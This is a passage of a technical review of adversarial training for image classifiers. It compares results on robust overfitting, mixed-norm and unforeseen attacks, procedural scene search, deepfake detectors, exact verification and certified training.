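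They also tested cause more directly by removing images from training. Without the hardest 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, robust accuracy rose from 51.8% to 53.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.2% to 84.7%. Without the easiest 10,000, robust accuracy fell to 49.7%. When they removed more than about a fifth of the images, starting with the hardest, the gain began to shrink. Liu and colleagues likewise found that the harder images still helped if training stopped early. Hard images therefore seem to help at first but do harm once the network starts to memorise them.

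Lee and colleagues offer further evidence of memorisation. A network trained with the 5,000 hardest images could reach 100% robust accuracy on them, but one trained without them had 0%. Part of this gap arises because they chose images that similar networks kept getting wrong. In a second experiment, which avoids this problem, they gave the hardest 5,000 images random labels. Robust accuracy on test images was almost unchanged, so the correct labels had contributed little to it.

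Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, in which fitting harder images forces a network's output to change more sharply with its input. They prove a lower bound on this sharpness, but for trained networks they estimate an upper bound. The estimated upper bound was about 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest, which is consistent with the theory but does not confirm it.

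Some of the hardest images are ambiguous or have the wrong label. For these, a better search would only produce more convincing examples of a wrong answer. In Liu and colleagues' tests, IAAT, which sets a separate budget for each image, gave smaller budgets to harder images, with a correlation of 0.88. They point to a method that did the opposite, putting more weight on images that PGD broke quickly, but adaptive attacks later defeated it.

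Wei and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to a change in which features the network uses. Wheels, for example, help separate cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" when the image shows a car. Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels, but this makes the network easier to fool on new images. Their measure of how much the network uses features shared between classes rose until the most robust checkpoint and then declined.

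Shared features decline during robust overfitting, but that doesn't establish which causes the other. The two explanations are also compatible, because a car that looks like a truck would probably be a hard image. One could test this by removing the hard images and checking whether the shared features remain.

Both explanations predict that softer labels, such as 80% "car" and 20% "truck", should help. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, a network that learned partly from another network's answers kept most of its shared features to the end. In a fast training method that reuses perturbations, Liu and colleagues replaced fixed labels with a running average of the model's own answers. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.5% to 51.2%, while only giving hard images less weight raised it to 46.2%. Softening every label equally had no consistent effect in Gowal and colleagues' experiments.

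### Gains from search, data, averaging and model size

Most of Gowal and colleagues' experiments change one thing from the same ten-step baseline, so their results can be roughly compared. The baseline had 50.8% robust accuracy when trained on CIFAR-10 alone and 58.4% when trained with the extra images.

| Change to the baseline | Gain in points, CIFAR-10 alone | Gain in points, with extra images |
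|---|---|---|
| 16 attack steps instead of 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training budget of 9.6/255 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TRADES | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Weight averaging (best of nine settings) | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Larger network (WRN-46-20) | 2.4 | 2.7 |

The extra images added 7.6 points, more than any change in the table. The setup with extra images also used larger batches and longer training, but it still reached 57.4% at the baseline's 200 epochs. Averaging helped less here than in the FastAT Benchmark, where it added 6.2 points to PGD training. Still using a ten-step training attack, Gowal and colleagues combined TRADES, averaging, an even larger network and a different activation function, and reached 57.2% under AutoAttack without extra images and 65.9% with them.

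More recent results also show a clear benefit from model size. Gonçalves and colleagues trained every model with the same ten-step attack and tested it on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack:

| Training method | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-34-10 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| TRADES | 47.0% | 49.3% |
| MART | 45.9% | 48.5% |

The larger network raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.9 points. The paper's own module, which rescales the network's internal activations, raised the PGD-trained ResNet-18's accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but by only 3.0 under AutoAttack.

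The gains from extra data and from handling hard images differently can also add up. Liu and colleagues took a network with 52.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and trained it for five more epochs on additional images, which raised its accuracy to 55.5%. When they also gave hard images less weight and kept the network's outputs on attacked images close to those on clean images, accuracy rose to 57.0%.

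A better search therefore helps most when the training attack is very weak. Beyond about eight well-sized steps, more data and larger models have brought larger gains than further steps. But all these attacks follow gradients, so we cannot tell from the small gain with 16 steps how much more robust a model would be if the search found the true worst case.

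## Experiments with unfamiliar and mixed attack types

Even if an attack always found the worst change in its perturbation set, a model trained against it would still be open to changes outside that set. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value in an image to change by up to 0.031. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows a single value to change by 0.5, about sixteen times as much. The ℓ2 set also excludes some changes that the ℓ∞ set allows. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a change with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

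### How far robustness carries over between norms

The 2024 survey by Zhao and colleagues lists accuracies on ImageNet under three norms for 12 adversarially trained networks. The third norm, ℓ1, limits the sum of the changes to all pixel values. These four networks show the range:

| Network | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.4% | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
| ViT-S, a small vision transformer | 66.6% | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
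| ConvNeXT-L with ConvStem | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14, with 1 billion weights | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

For all 12 networks, accuracy is 15 to 35 points lower under ℓ1 attacks than under ℓ∞ attacks. Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks is lower than under ℓ∞ for only eight of them. The table doesn't give the attack budgets or the norm used in training, so some of these gaps may come from the choice of budgets. But the networks in the first two rows have nearly equal accuracy under ℓ∞ and differ by 18 points under ℓ1, so accuracy under ℓ∞ is a poor guide to accuracy under the other norms.

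*Auto-ART* (2026) found similar gaps in ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Compared with their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, their accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm. For models trained on ℓ∞ attacks, the worst norm was consistently ℓ1.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that robustness to one norm can conflict with robustness to another. Their artificial data have one strong feature, which usually equals the label (+1 or −1), and many weak features that are slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 in the label's direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 300 in that direction and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of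 the time.

An ℓ∞ attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 shifts the mean of the sum to −300 but barely affects the strong feature. An ℓ1 attacker who can change the features by a total of 2 can flip the strong feature but can move the sum by only 2. A model that relies on the sum therefore resists ℓ1 attacks but fails under ℓ∞ attacks, and the reverse is true of a model that relies on the strong feature. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier for these data can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks. They note that real data are much more complex, so the proof does not show that the same trade-off exists for photographs.

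### Three ways to mix attacks

The obvious remedy is to train on several perturbation sets, S₁ to Sₙ. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions. Average training uses the adversarial examples from every type:

min_θ E[ (1/n) Σᵢ max_(δ ∈ Sᵢ) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Worst-type training runs the same searches but keeps only the most damaging example for each input:

min_θ E[ maxᵢ max_(δ ∈ Sᵢ) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

If an image has losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0 under three attacks, average training tries to lower their mean, 0.9, while worst-type training tries to lower only the 2.0. According to *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* (2022), average training suits an attacker who picks a type at random, and worst-type training suits one who picks the best type for each input. A security evaluation normally assumes the second attacker. Both methods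 need more searches as the number of types grows. A variant of average training takes less computation because it draws one type at random each time.

In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) instead build one attack that can switch norms at every step. Their multi steepest descent (MSD) starts from the current change δₜ and tries one step for each norm p:

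δₚ = Πₚ( δₜ + vₚ(δₜ) )

vₚ is the step that raises the loss fastest under the ℓₚ norm, and Πₚ returns the result to that norm's perturbation set. For ℓ∞, vₚ moves every pixel equally, as in PGD, while for ℓ1 it moves only the few pixels with the largest gradients. MSD keeps whichever δₚ gives the highest loss and starts the next step from it.

If the separate searches were exact, worst-type training would already find the worst change across all the sets, and MSD could not improve on it. Any advantage of MSD must therefore come from a better search, for example because an ℓ1 step reaches a region that an ℓ∞ search would miss.

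### What mixing costs under each single attack

Maini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 0.03 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. They tested it with many attacks, including some that use no gradients. The last column gives the union accuracy, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

| Trained on | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
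|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst type | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Average | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The model trained with MSD scores 2.7 points lower under ℓ∞ attacks than the model trained on ℓ∞ alone, and 2.7 points higher under ℓ2 attacks than the model trained on ℓ2 alone. The ℓ1 results can't be compared fairly because the model trained on ℓ1 alone resisted ℓ1 PGD but not the gradient-free attacks.

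Mixing attack types reduced robust accuracy much more on MNIST. MSD's accuracy under ℓ∞ was 62.7%, compared with 90.3% for ℓ∞ training, although it lost only 1.3 points under ℓ2 and 5.0 under ℓ1. Tramèr and Boneh trace part of the difficulty to filters that ignore pixel values below a threshold. These filters give real protection against ℓ∞ attacks but also cause gradient masking for the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks used in training.

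Worst-type training beat average training on MNIST, with a union accuracy of 42.1% against 34.9%, but lost to it on CIFAR-10. A possible reason is that the attacks differ in strength. In *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019), worst-type training was slightly better overall, but neither method always won when one attack was much stronger than the other. A strong attack can supply nearly all the worst examples, so the model trains little on the weaker one. Tuning also mattered on MNIST, where only about 10% of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried for worst-type training gave a union accuracy above 40%, while about 40% of those for MSD gave one above 50%.

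Tramèr and Boneh found moderate losses of accuracy with other budgets and pairs of attacks. On CIFAR-10, models trained separately on each attack type reached 71.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ and 66.2% under ℓ1, so a single model that matched both could have a union accuracy of up to 66.2%. Worst-type training reached 61.1%. On MNIST, training on both ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations and shifts, rather than on each type alone, lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 89.6% under ℓ∞ and from 94.6% to 85.6% under rotations and shifts.

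Recent improvements come mostly from changes to the network or the training loss. *S2O* (2026) adds a regulariser based on weight statistics to an existing mixing method and reports the highest union accuracy in its comparison. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each input to specialised parts of a network. On CIFAR-100, it reaches a union accuracy of 18.2%, compared with 15.2% for MSD, so it still fails on about four in five images when the attacker can choose the norm. On ImageNet-100, the figures are 39.7% and 35.8%.

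### Attacks that combine two types

A model that resists each type separately may still fail when an attacker spends part of the budget on each. Tramèr and Boneh tested such attacks, which use a fraction β of one budget and 1 − β of the other, on models from worst-type training:

| Dataset and types | Accuracy, attacker picks one type | Accuracy, attacker combines them |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ with rotations and shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
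| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with rotations and shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ with ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

Against a linear model, an attacker gains nothing by mixing norms. If the full ℓ∞ budget lowers the score by 3 and the full ℓ1 budget lowers it by 2, using half of each lowers it by 2.5. Tramèr and Boneh take the last row as agreement with this result, although it shows a loss of three points rather than none. The argument does not apply to rotations, which move pixels before the ℓ∞ attack changes their values.

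### Tests on attacks left out of training

No one can list every future attack in advance. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore used six attacks only for testing: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to an image's compressed JPEG version, and optimised patterns of fog, snow and striped noise.

Each attack runs at six strengths. The score is the model's total accuracy across them, divided by the total for models trained on that attack and multiplied by 100. For example, a model that averages 20% accuracy scores 40 if the models trained on that attack average 50%. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, with budgets on the scale from 0 to 255.

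| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞ score | Mean score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, budget 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, budget 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some robustness carries over to unforeseen attacks, since even the weakest of these adversarially trained models scores more than twice as high as the ordinary one. But raising the ℓ∞ budget from 4 to 32 adds 16 points to the ℓ∞ score and takes 10.5 off the score against unforeseen attacks. An evaluation that used only ℓ∞ attacks would therefore have favoured the model that does worse against unforeseen ones. ℓ2 training does better, and its budget of 2,400 comes to only about 6 per value when spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image.

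Measured robustness also depends on the strength of the test attack. One model trained against ℓ2 attacks appeared to resist small elastic distortions, but tests with larger ones showed that its robustness had not carried over. The strongest distortions can confuse people too, so the low accuracy on them may partly reflect images that no longer fit their labels.

Outside images, training on one attack can give almost no robustness to another. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared PGD with MalGuise, a tree-search attack on malware detectors. Training on MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training on PGD did not reliably help against MalGuise, even with a larger PGD budget.

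### Perceptual distance as the limit

Another approach is to define the perturbation set by how different two images look. Shifting a photograph by one pixel changes many values but hardly alters its appearance. Perceptual distances try to account for this by comparing the internal activations of a neural network. Zhao and colleagues give the formula for a common one, LPIPS:

d(x, x′) = Σₗ αₗ ‖fₗ(x′) − fₗ(x)‖²

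Here fₗ(x) is the list of activations at layer l, and αₗ is that layer's weight. Laidlaw and others proposed perceptual adversarial training, which searches for the highest loss among images x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε. In principle, a single set of such images can include small warps, colour shifts and pixel noise.

A network computes the distance, however, so an attack may find images that the network treats as close but a person would not. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) include perceptual training among the defences meant for unforeseen attacks, and judge that these defences do not achieve high robustness across attacks.

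Another method, from Addepalli and others, uses the distance to keep the labels correct. For images that should keep their label, the attack maximises the cross-entropy minus λ·d(x, x′) to avoid changes a person would notice. In Zhao and colleagues' survey, models trained this way have 50.9% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, about two points more than with PGD training, but that test covers only ℓ∞ changes.

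### Searching over scenes instead of pixels

An attack can also build a new scene whose correct label is known. In *Procedural Adversarial Learning*, Nugent and Deng (2026) do this with programs that turn 13 to 69 settings, such as lighting, furniture layout and body pose, into an image and its exact label. The attacker searches over these settings, so it can make larger visual changes than a small pixel budget would allow.

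The training method, Simple-PAT, fills each batch of 256 scenes with 32 random ones and 224 from 16 parallel searches. The searches use CMA-ES, which samples a group of settings, measures the model's error on each, and shifts later samples towards the settings with the highest error. Every 40 steps, Simple-PAT restarts the weakest quarter of the searches. To encourage variety, it favours searches that find high errors far from the others.

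Nugent and Deng tested the trained models with six kinds of search, each with a million queries per model, and also tried every model on the worst scenes found for the others. In human pose estimation, the worst error was 742 mm with training on random scenes and 389 mm with Simple-PAT, while the median error rose from 16 mm to 27 mm. Simple-PAT had the lowest average worst-case error on all four tasks.

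On Chair-Simple, where the model marks which pixels belong to a chair, the size of the method's lead depended heavily on the kind of search. The table shows the highest loss that selected searches found, averaged over five training runs. "Tilted" training, the best of the alternatives here, uses random scenes but gives more weight to those with high loss.

| Evaluation search | Random scenes | Tilted | Simple-PAT |
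|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 4.52 | 2.99 | 0.07 |
| Genetic algorithm | 4.70 | 3.10 | 0.62 |
| TuRBO, which fits a model of the loss to choose its next queries | 4.44 | 3.05 | 1.71 |
| All searches, plus scenes found for other models | 4.78 | 3.21 | 2.16 |

Simple-PAT's loss is about 40 times lower than tilted training's under CMA-ES, but only a third lower under the strongest test. All the searches do similar damage to the other two models, which suggests that much of Simple-PAT's extra advantage under CMA-ES is specific to the kind of search used in training. The evaluation version of CMA-ES was far stronger than the training version, so the similarity in method is a more likely explanation than the number of queries.

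Training was also unstable. On a task of estimating a surface's slope, where Simple-PAT's lead over the best alternative was smallest, 2 of 15 runs had worst errors above 40°, although the median was 24.5°. Results also depended on the design of the scene generator. In an early version of Chair-Simple, small changes to an object's position also changed its colour unpredictably. Simple-PAT did no better than tilted training on that version, probably because nearby settings no longer had similar difficulty, so a search had no pattern to follow.

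### Training that adapts to new attacks

When a new attack appears, a developer can fine-tune the model on it, but plain fine-tuning tends to reduce robustness to earlier attacks. Dai and colleagues limit this loss with a penalty on how far an attack can move the model's class scores, h(x). It rests on a bound for the difference between the model's losses under two attacks, L₁ and L₂:

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M · average[ max_(x′ ∈ C₁) ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ + max_(x′ ∈ C₂) ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ ] + D

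C₁ and C₂ are the images that the first and second attacks may produce, M is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the scores, and D accounts for the finite sample. If neither attack can move the scores far, the two losses must be similar.

However, two losses can be similar and both high. A model that gives every image the same scores makes the bracket zero but is still wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10, so the penalty has to be balanced against accuracy. Before a new attack is known, training can directly reduce only the known attack's term. Experiments are needed to find out whether this also reduces the other term.

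Dai and colleagues trained models on one attack for 100 epochs, then fine-tuned them for 10 epochs on each new attack as it was introduced. Adding a penalty based on adversarial perturbations raised union accuracy by 5.48% across ℓ2 changes, warping and recolouring. A penalty based on random noise took less compute and also helped in the initial training, but fine-tuning required the adversarial penalty to preserve the model's earlier robustness.

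### Examples built on other models

Attacks can also add variety by using different models to build their examples. Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and others introduced in 2017, takes some of its examples from separate, already trained networks. Those networks stay fixed, so the model being trained cannot weaken these examples by distorting its own gradients. It also trains on the kind of examples that a black-box attacker would transfer from a substitute network.

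Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) tested both kinds of variety in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, using five detectors of faked faces. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and FPBA, which also changes an image's frequencies, all with a budget of 9/255. When the attacker used a different detector design from the defender's, 34.2% of attacked images fooled detectors trained on PGD examples from their own design. The figure was 14.4% for detectors trained on PGD examples from several designs.

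In the leave-one-out tests, Serrano and colleagues trained detectors on two of the attacks and tested them on the third. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors got wrong. In the last two columns, the test images come from another dataset and the attacker uses another detector design.

| Attack left out | Familiar data and design, no adversarial training | Familiar data and design, trained on the other two | New data and design, no adversarial training | New data and design, trained on the other two |
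|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPBA | 85.8% | 35.7% | 51.5% | 66.2% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 29.7% | 49.2% | 56.5% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 29.7% | 66.7% | 72.9% |

Training on two attacks removed more than half of the failures under the third on familiar data, but it made all three attacks more successful on a new dataset with a different design. Some of the errors on the new dataset are ordinary mistakes, since the detectors were already much less accurate on its clean images. However, performance on those images improved slightly with adversarial training, so ordinary mistakes do not explain the rise.

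Serrano and colleagues built every test attack on the original, undefended detectors, even in the setting they call white-box, so these tests are easier than they sound. Training on all three attacks cut the error rate to 1.1% in that setting, but an attacker who used the retrained detector's own gradients would probably cause many more errors. They also made the training examples in advance, rather than against the model as it learned.

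### When variety spreads training too thin

In the deepfake study, adversarial images made up 20% of the training set regardless of how many attacks were used, so adding an attack left fewer examples of each. Detectors trained only on FGSM or only on FPBA misclassified 51% or 52% of PGD images, averaged over the five designs. Training on both reduced this to 29.7%. But adding FGSM to PGD training raised the error on FPBA images from 29.5% to 35.7%. FGSM is a one-step relative of PGD, so it probably took up half of the adversarial examples without adding many new kinds of failure.

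Training on all three attacks with several detector designs lowered the error rate from 20.1% to 6.2% when the attacker used a different design, but raised it from 1.1% to 5.2% when the attacker used the same one. There were at least a dozen combinations of attack and design, and each supplied less than 2% of the training images. One detector's error under FGSM rose from 4.6% to 19.4%. The trade-off is reasonable if the attacker's model is unknown, but not if the main threat is an attacker with a copy of the detector.

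Some conflicts between attacks would remain even with more training examples of each. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) started from an ℓ∞-robust CIFAR-10 model and fine-tuned it separately on each of 21 attacks for three epochs. Training on attacks limited by a norm improved robustness to most semantic attacks, which change properties such as colour or brightness, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to the norm-limited ones. Each run used only one attack, so this loss cannot come from dividing the training among several attacks, although a longer run that mixed old and new attacks might have reduced it.

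Limited data may be another cause. Tramèr and Boneh's mixed CIFAR-10 models classified every attacked training image correctly, but their union accuracy on test images was at most 66%. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the models memorised training images because they could not find features that resist both attacks. If so, a mixture needs more training images as well as more attacks. The deepfake study cannot separate these causes because it never added an attack without changing the number of examples from the other attacks.

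## Exact solvers and stronger attacks as checks on robustness

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound, so a better attack could lower any of the robust accuracies reported so far. A certificate limits the true value from the other side. For any model and perturbation set,

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which a certificate exists. For one small CIFAR-10 network, RobustBench lists a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under AutoAttack of 32.64%, at a budget of 8/255. The true robust accuracy lies between the two, so only 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided.

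The two bounds can also be far apart. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a seven-layer network with PGD for the same budget. The network had 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten test images. The verifier's failure to find a proof is not evidence of a weakness, so this network may well be more robust than the small one.

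| Check | What success on an image proves | What failure on an image proves |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, such as PGD or AutoAttack | Some permitted change fools the model | Nothing |
| Verifier that uses approximate bounds | No permitted change fools the model | Nothing |
| Exact solver | Whether or not such a change exists | Nothing, if it runs out of time |
| Randomised smoothing | With high probability, no change within a certain ℓ2 distance alters the smoothed model's answer | Nothing |

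Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample refutes a robustness certificate. A claim of 50% robust accuracy already allows for failures on half the images, so only an attack that lowers the percentage can refute it.

### Nearest adversarial examples on a small network

An exact solver can find the nearest adversarial example by repeatedly halving the range of possible distances. Suppose an attack has found one at a distance of 0.2. The solver checks whether there is another within 0.1. If there is, it tries 0.05 next, and if not, 0.15.

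In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used the Reluplex solver to test two versions of an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units, one trained normally and one trained with PGD. For each of ten digit images, they searched for the nearest image that the network would assign to each of the nine wrong classes, stopping when the range of possible distances was narrower than 0.001. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the solver finished 38 of the 90 searches on the normally trained network and 81 on the PGD-trained one.

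In the 35 cases that the exact solver finished on both networks, the average ℓ∞ distance to the nearest adversarial example was 0.039 for the ordinary network and 0.165 for the PGD-trained one. PGD training therefore moved the nearest adversarial examples about four times as far away on average, and no ℓ∞ attack could find closer ones in these cases. But the cases come from at most ten digit images, and in 7 of the 35 the nearest adversarial example was closer after PGD training, by an average of 12.8%.

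Each search started from an example found by the Carlini and Wagner attack, which uses gradients to find a small change that works. The attack's examples were typically about 12% further from the original input than the nearest adversarial examples on the ordinary network, and 11% further on the PGD-trained one. If PGD training had merely hidden adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks, the gap should have been larger on the PGD-trained network. This is only indirect evidence about the training attack, because Carlini and colleagues did not measure how close PGD's own examples came to the nearest ones.

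Some individual gaps were much larger. For one image of a 9, the nearest adversarial examples on the PGD-trained network were 21% to 47% closer than those the attack found. In the most extreme cases, gradient descent first moved away from the nearest example. It found that example when started slightly closer to it, but taking random steps before the descent did not help much. Random restarts, the usual way to strengthen PGD, may therefore do little for such images.

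### How many failures PGD misses

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact robust accuracies to measure how much PGD overestimates them. Their solver uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear once we know which units have positive input.

A network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal to 0.5, and an attack can change each by up to 0.1. Its two hidden units output max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), and the correct class leads by 0.3 minus the sum of these outputs. If only the first unit is on, the lead is 0.3 − (x₁ − x₂), which falls to its minimum of 0.1 at (0.6, 0.4). If only the second is on, the minimum is also 0.1, at (0.4, 0.6). If neither is on, the lead is 0.3. The lead is therefore always at least 0.1, which certifies that no attack within this limit can change the answer.

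For larger networks, the solver gives each uncertain unit a switch a, which is 1 for on and 0 for off. If the unit's input x lies between l (below zero) and u (above zero), its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a)

These conditions force y = x when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. Each switch can double the number of combinations, so exact search can take a long time. But a unit needs no switch if its input cannot change sign within the box. In one type of MNIST network with 4,804 units, an average of 546 units needed a switch after PGD training and 121 after certified training. The solver took 136 seconds per image on the PGD-trained network and 3.5 seconds on the certified-trained one.

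The table shows the MNIST networks for which Tjeng and colleagues settled every test image. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The last column, calculated from their error rates, gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed. An image is vulnerable if the network classifies it correctly but would misclassify it after some permitted change.

| Training | Budget | Error on clean images | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Breakable images that PGD missed |
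|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.1 | 4.0% | 9.0% | 9.7% | 12% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 1.9% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 11% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 4.2% | 9.5% | 10.7% | 18% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 11.4% | 22.7% | 25.8% | 21% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 26.1% | 39.2% | 49.0% | 43% |

On the PGD-trained network, PGD overstated robust accuracy by only 0.7 points. That network was trained against an unusually strong attack, with 200 steps and a budget of 0.15, which is 1.5 times the test budget. On a PGD-trained convolutional network, PGD found an error of 4.1%. The solver ran out of time on some images, so it could only place the true error between 4.2% and 7.2%.

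The largest shortfall, almost ten points, occurred on a network trained with a certified method. This result shows how much PGD can miss at a large budget, but it doesn't show how PGD training affects a network at that budget.

Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD, with one random start per image, nearly always succeeded when an adversarial example lay close to the original, but much less often when the nearest one was almost a full budget away, probably because the search reaches it from only a small part of the box. They warn that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by moving its adversarial examples to just inside the budget. PGD training could do this by accident, since it penalises only the examples that PGD finds. PGD's small shortfall on their fully solved PGD-trained network suggests that this did not happen much there.

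The solver also handled a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, running out of time on only 0.31% of images. But the network misclassified 73% of clean images. Certified training had also left fewer than 2,000 of its units uncertain, so the total number of units is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

A network can also become easier to verify without becoming more robust. Tjeng and colleagues took another MNIST network and set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero. The solver's upper bound on the error rate under attack fell from 30.8% to 18.3%, while the lower bound rose slightly, from 14.4% to 15.0%.

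### Training on interval bounds

Certified training tries to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove. Its most common form, interval bound propagation (IBP), tracks the range of each unit's possible values through the network, which gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead over each wrong class. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss computed from these bounds. The perturbation budget usually starts near zero and grows over many epochs, because training is otherwise unstable.

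In the two-input example, each input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so each hidden unit can output anything from 0 to 0.2. The two units cannot both output 0.2 at once, but IBP does not account for this. It subtracts both maximums and gets a lead of 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so it fails to certify a safe answer.

Training can raise this bound by making the network less sensitive. If the last layer multiplies each hidden output by 0.7 instead of 1, the bound becomes 0.3 − 0.28 = 0.02, which is enough for a certificate. But the network then responds less to the difference between x₁ and x₂, which it may need to tell other images apart. The intervals get looser with every layer, so a deep network must become much less sensitive to be certified, and its accuracy on clean images falls.

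Networks trained on tighter bounds have done worse than those trained on plain intervals, even though tighter bounds would seem to be the obvious solution. A likely reason, cited by Melis and colleagues, is that tighter bounds make the loss less continuous and harder to minimise.

### Mixing an attack with a bound

Recent methods combine the interval bound, which is too pessimistic, with an attack, which is too optimistic. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of the two losses:

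(1 − α) · L_PGD + α · L_IBP

In the example, a two-class logistic loss is 0.64 at the true worst lead of 0.1 and 0.74 at the interval bound of −0.1. With α = 0.1, the mixed loss is 0.65. SABR instead uses PGD to find a harmful point and computes intervals only over a smaller box around it. TAPS computes intervals through the first part of the network and runs an attack on the rest.

Melis and colleagues developed AD-CERT, which adds a second network already trained with PGD. The attack term in its loss measures how far the new network's output on an attacked image is from the PGD-trained network's output on the clean image. The interval term stays the same.

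These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that a network is robust. The certificates come from a verifier that checks each test image after training. Melis and colleagues used one that combines approximate bounds with an exact search, and gave it up to 1,000 seconds per image. All the networks below have the same seven-layer design, and the IBP results come from an earlier benchmark.

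| Dataset and budget | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.5% | – | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.5% | – | 35.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.8% | 33.2% | About 0% |
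| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.8% | 19.8% (certified, so at least this) | 19.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The zeros are rough estimates, since each is based on only ten images. Even if the verifier could certify a tenth of all test images, it would certify none in a random sample of ten about a third of the time.

At the small CIFAR-10 budget, AD-CERT's certified accuracy is 9 points higher than IBP's, and its clean accuracy is 12 points higher. At the larger budget of 8/255, the gain in certified accuracy is only half a point. SortNet reaches 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255, but it uses a special design that limits how fast its output can change.

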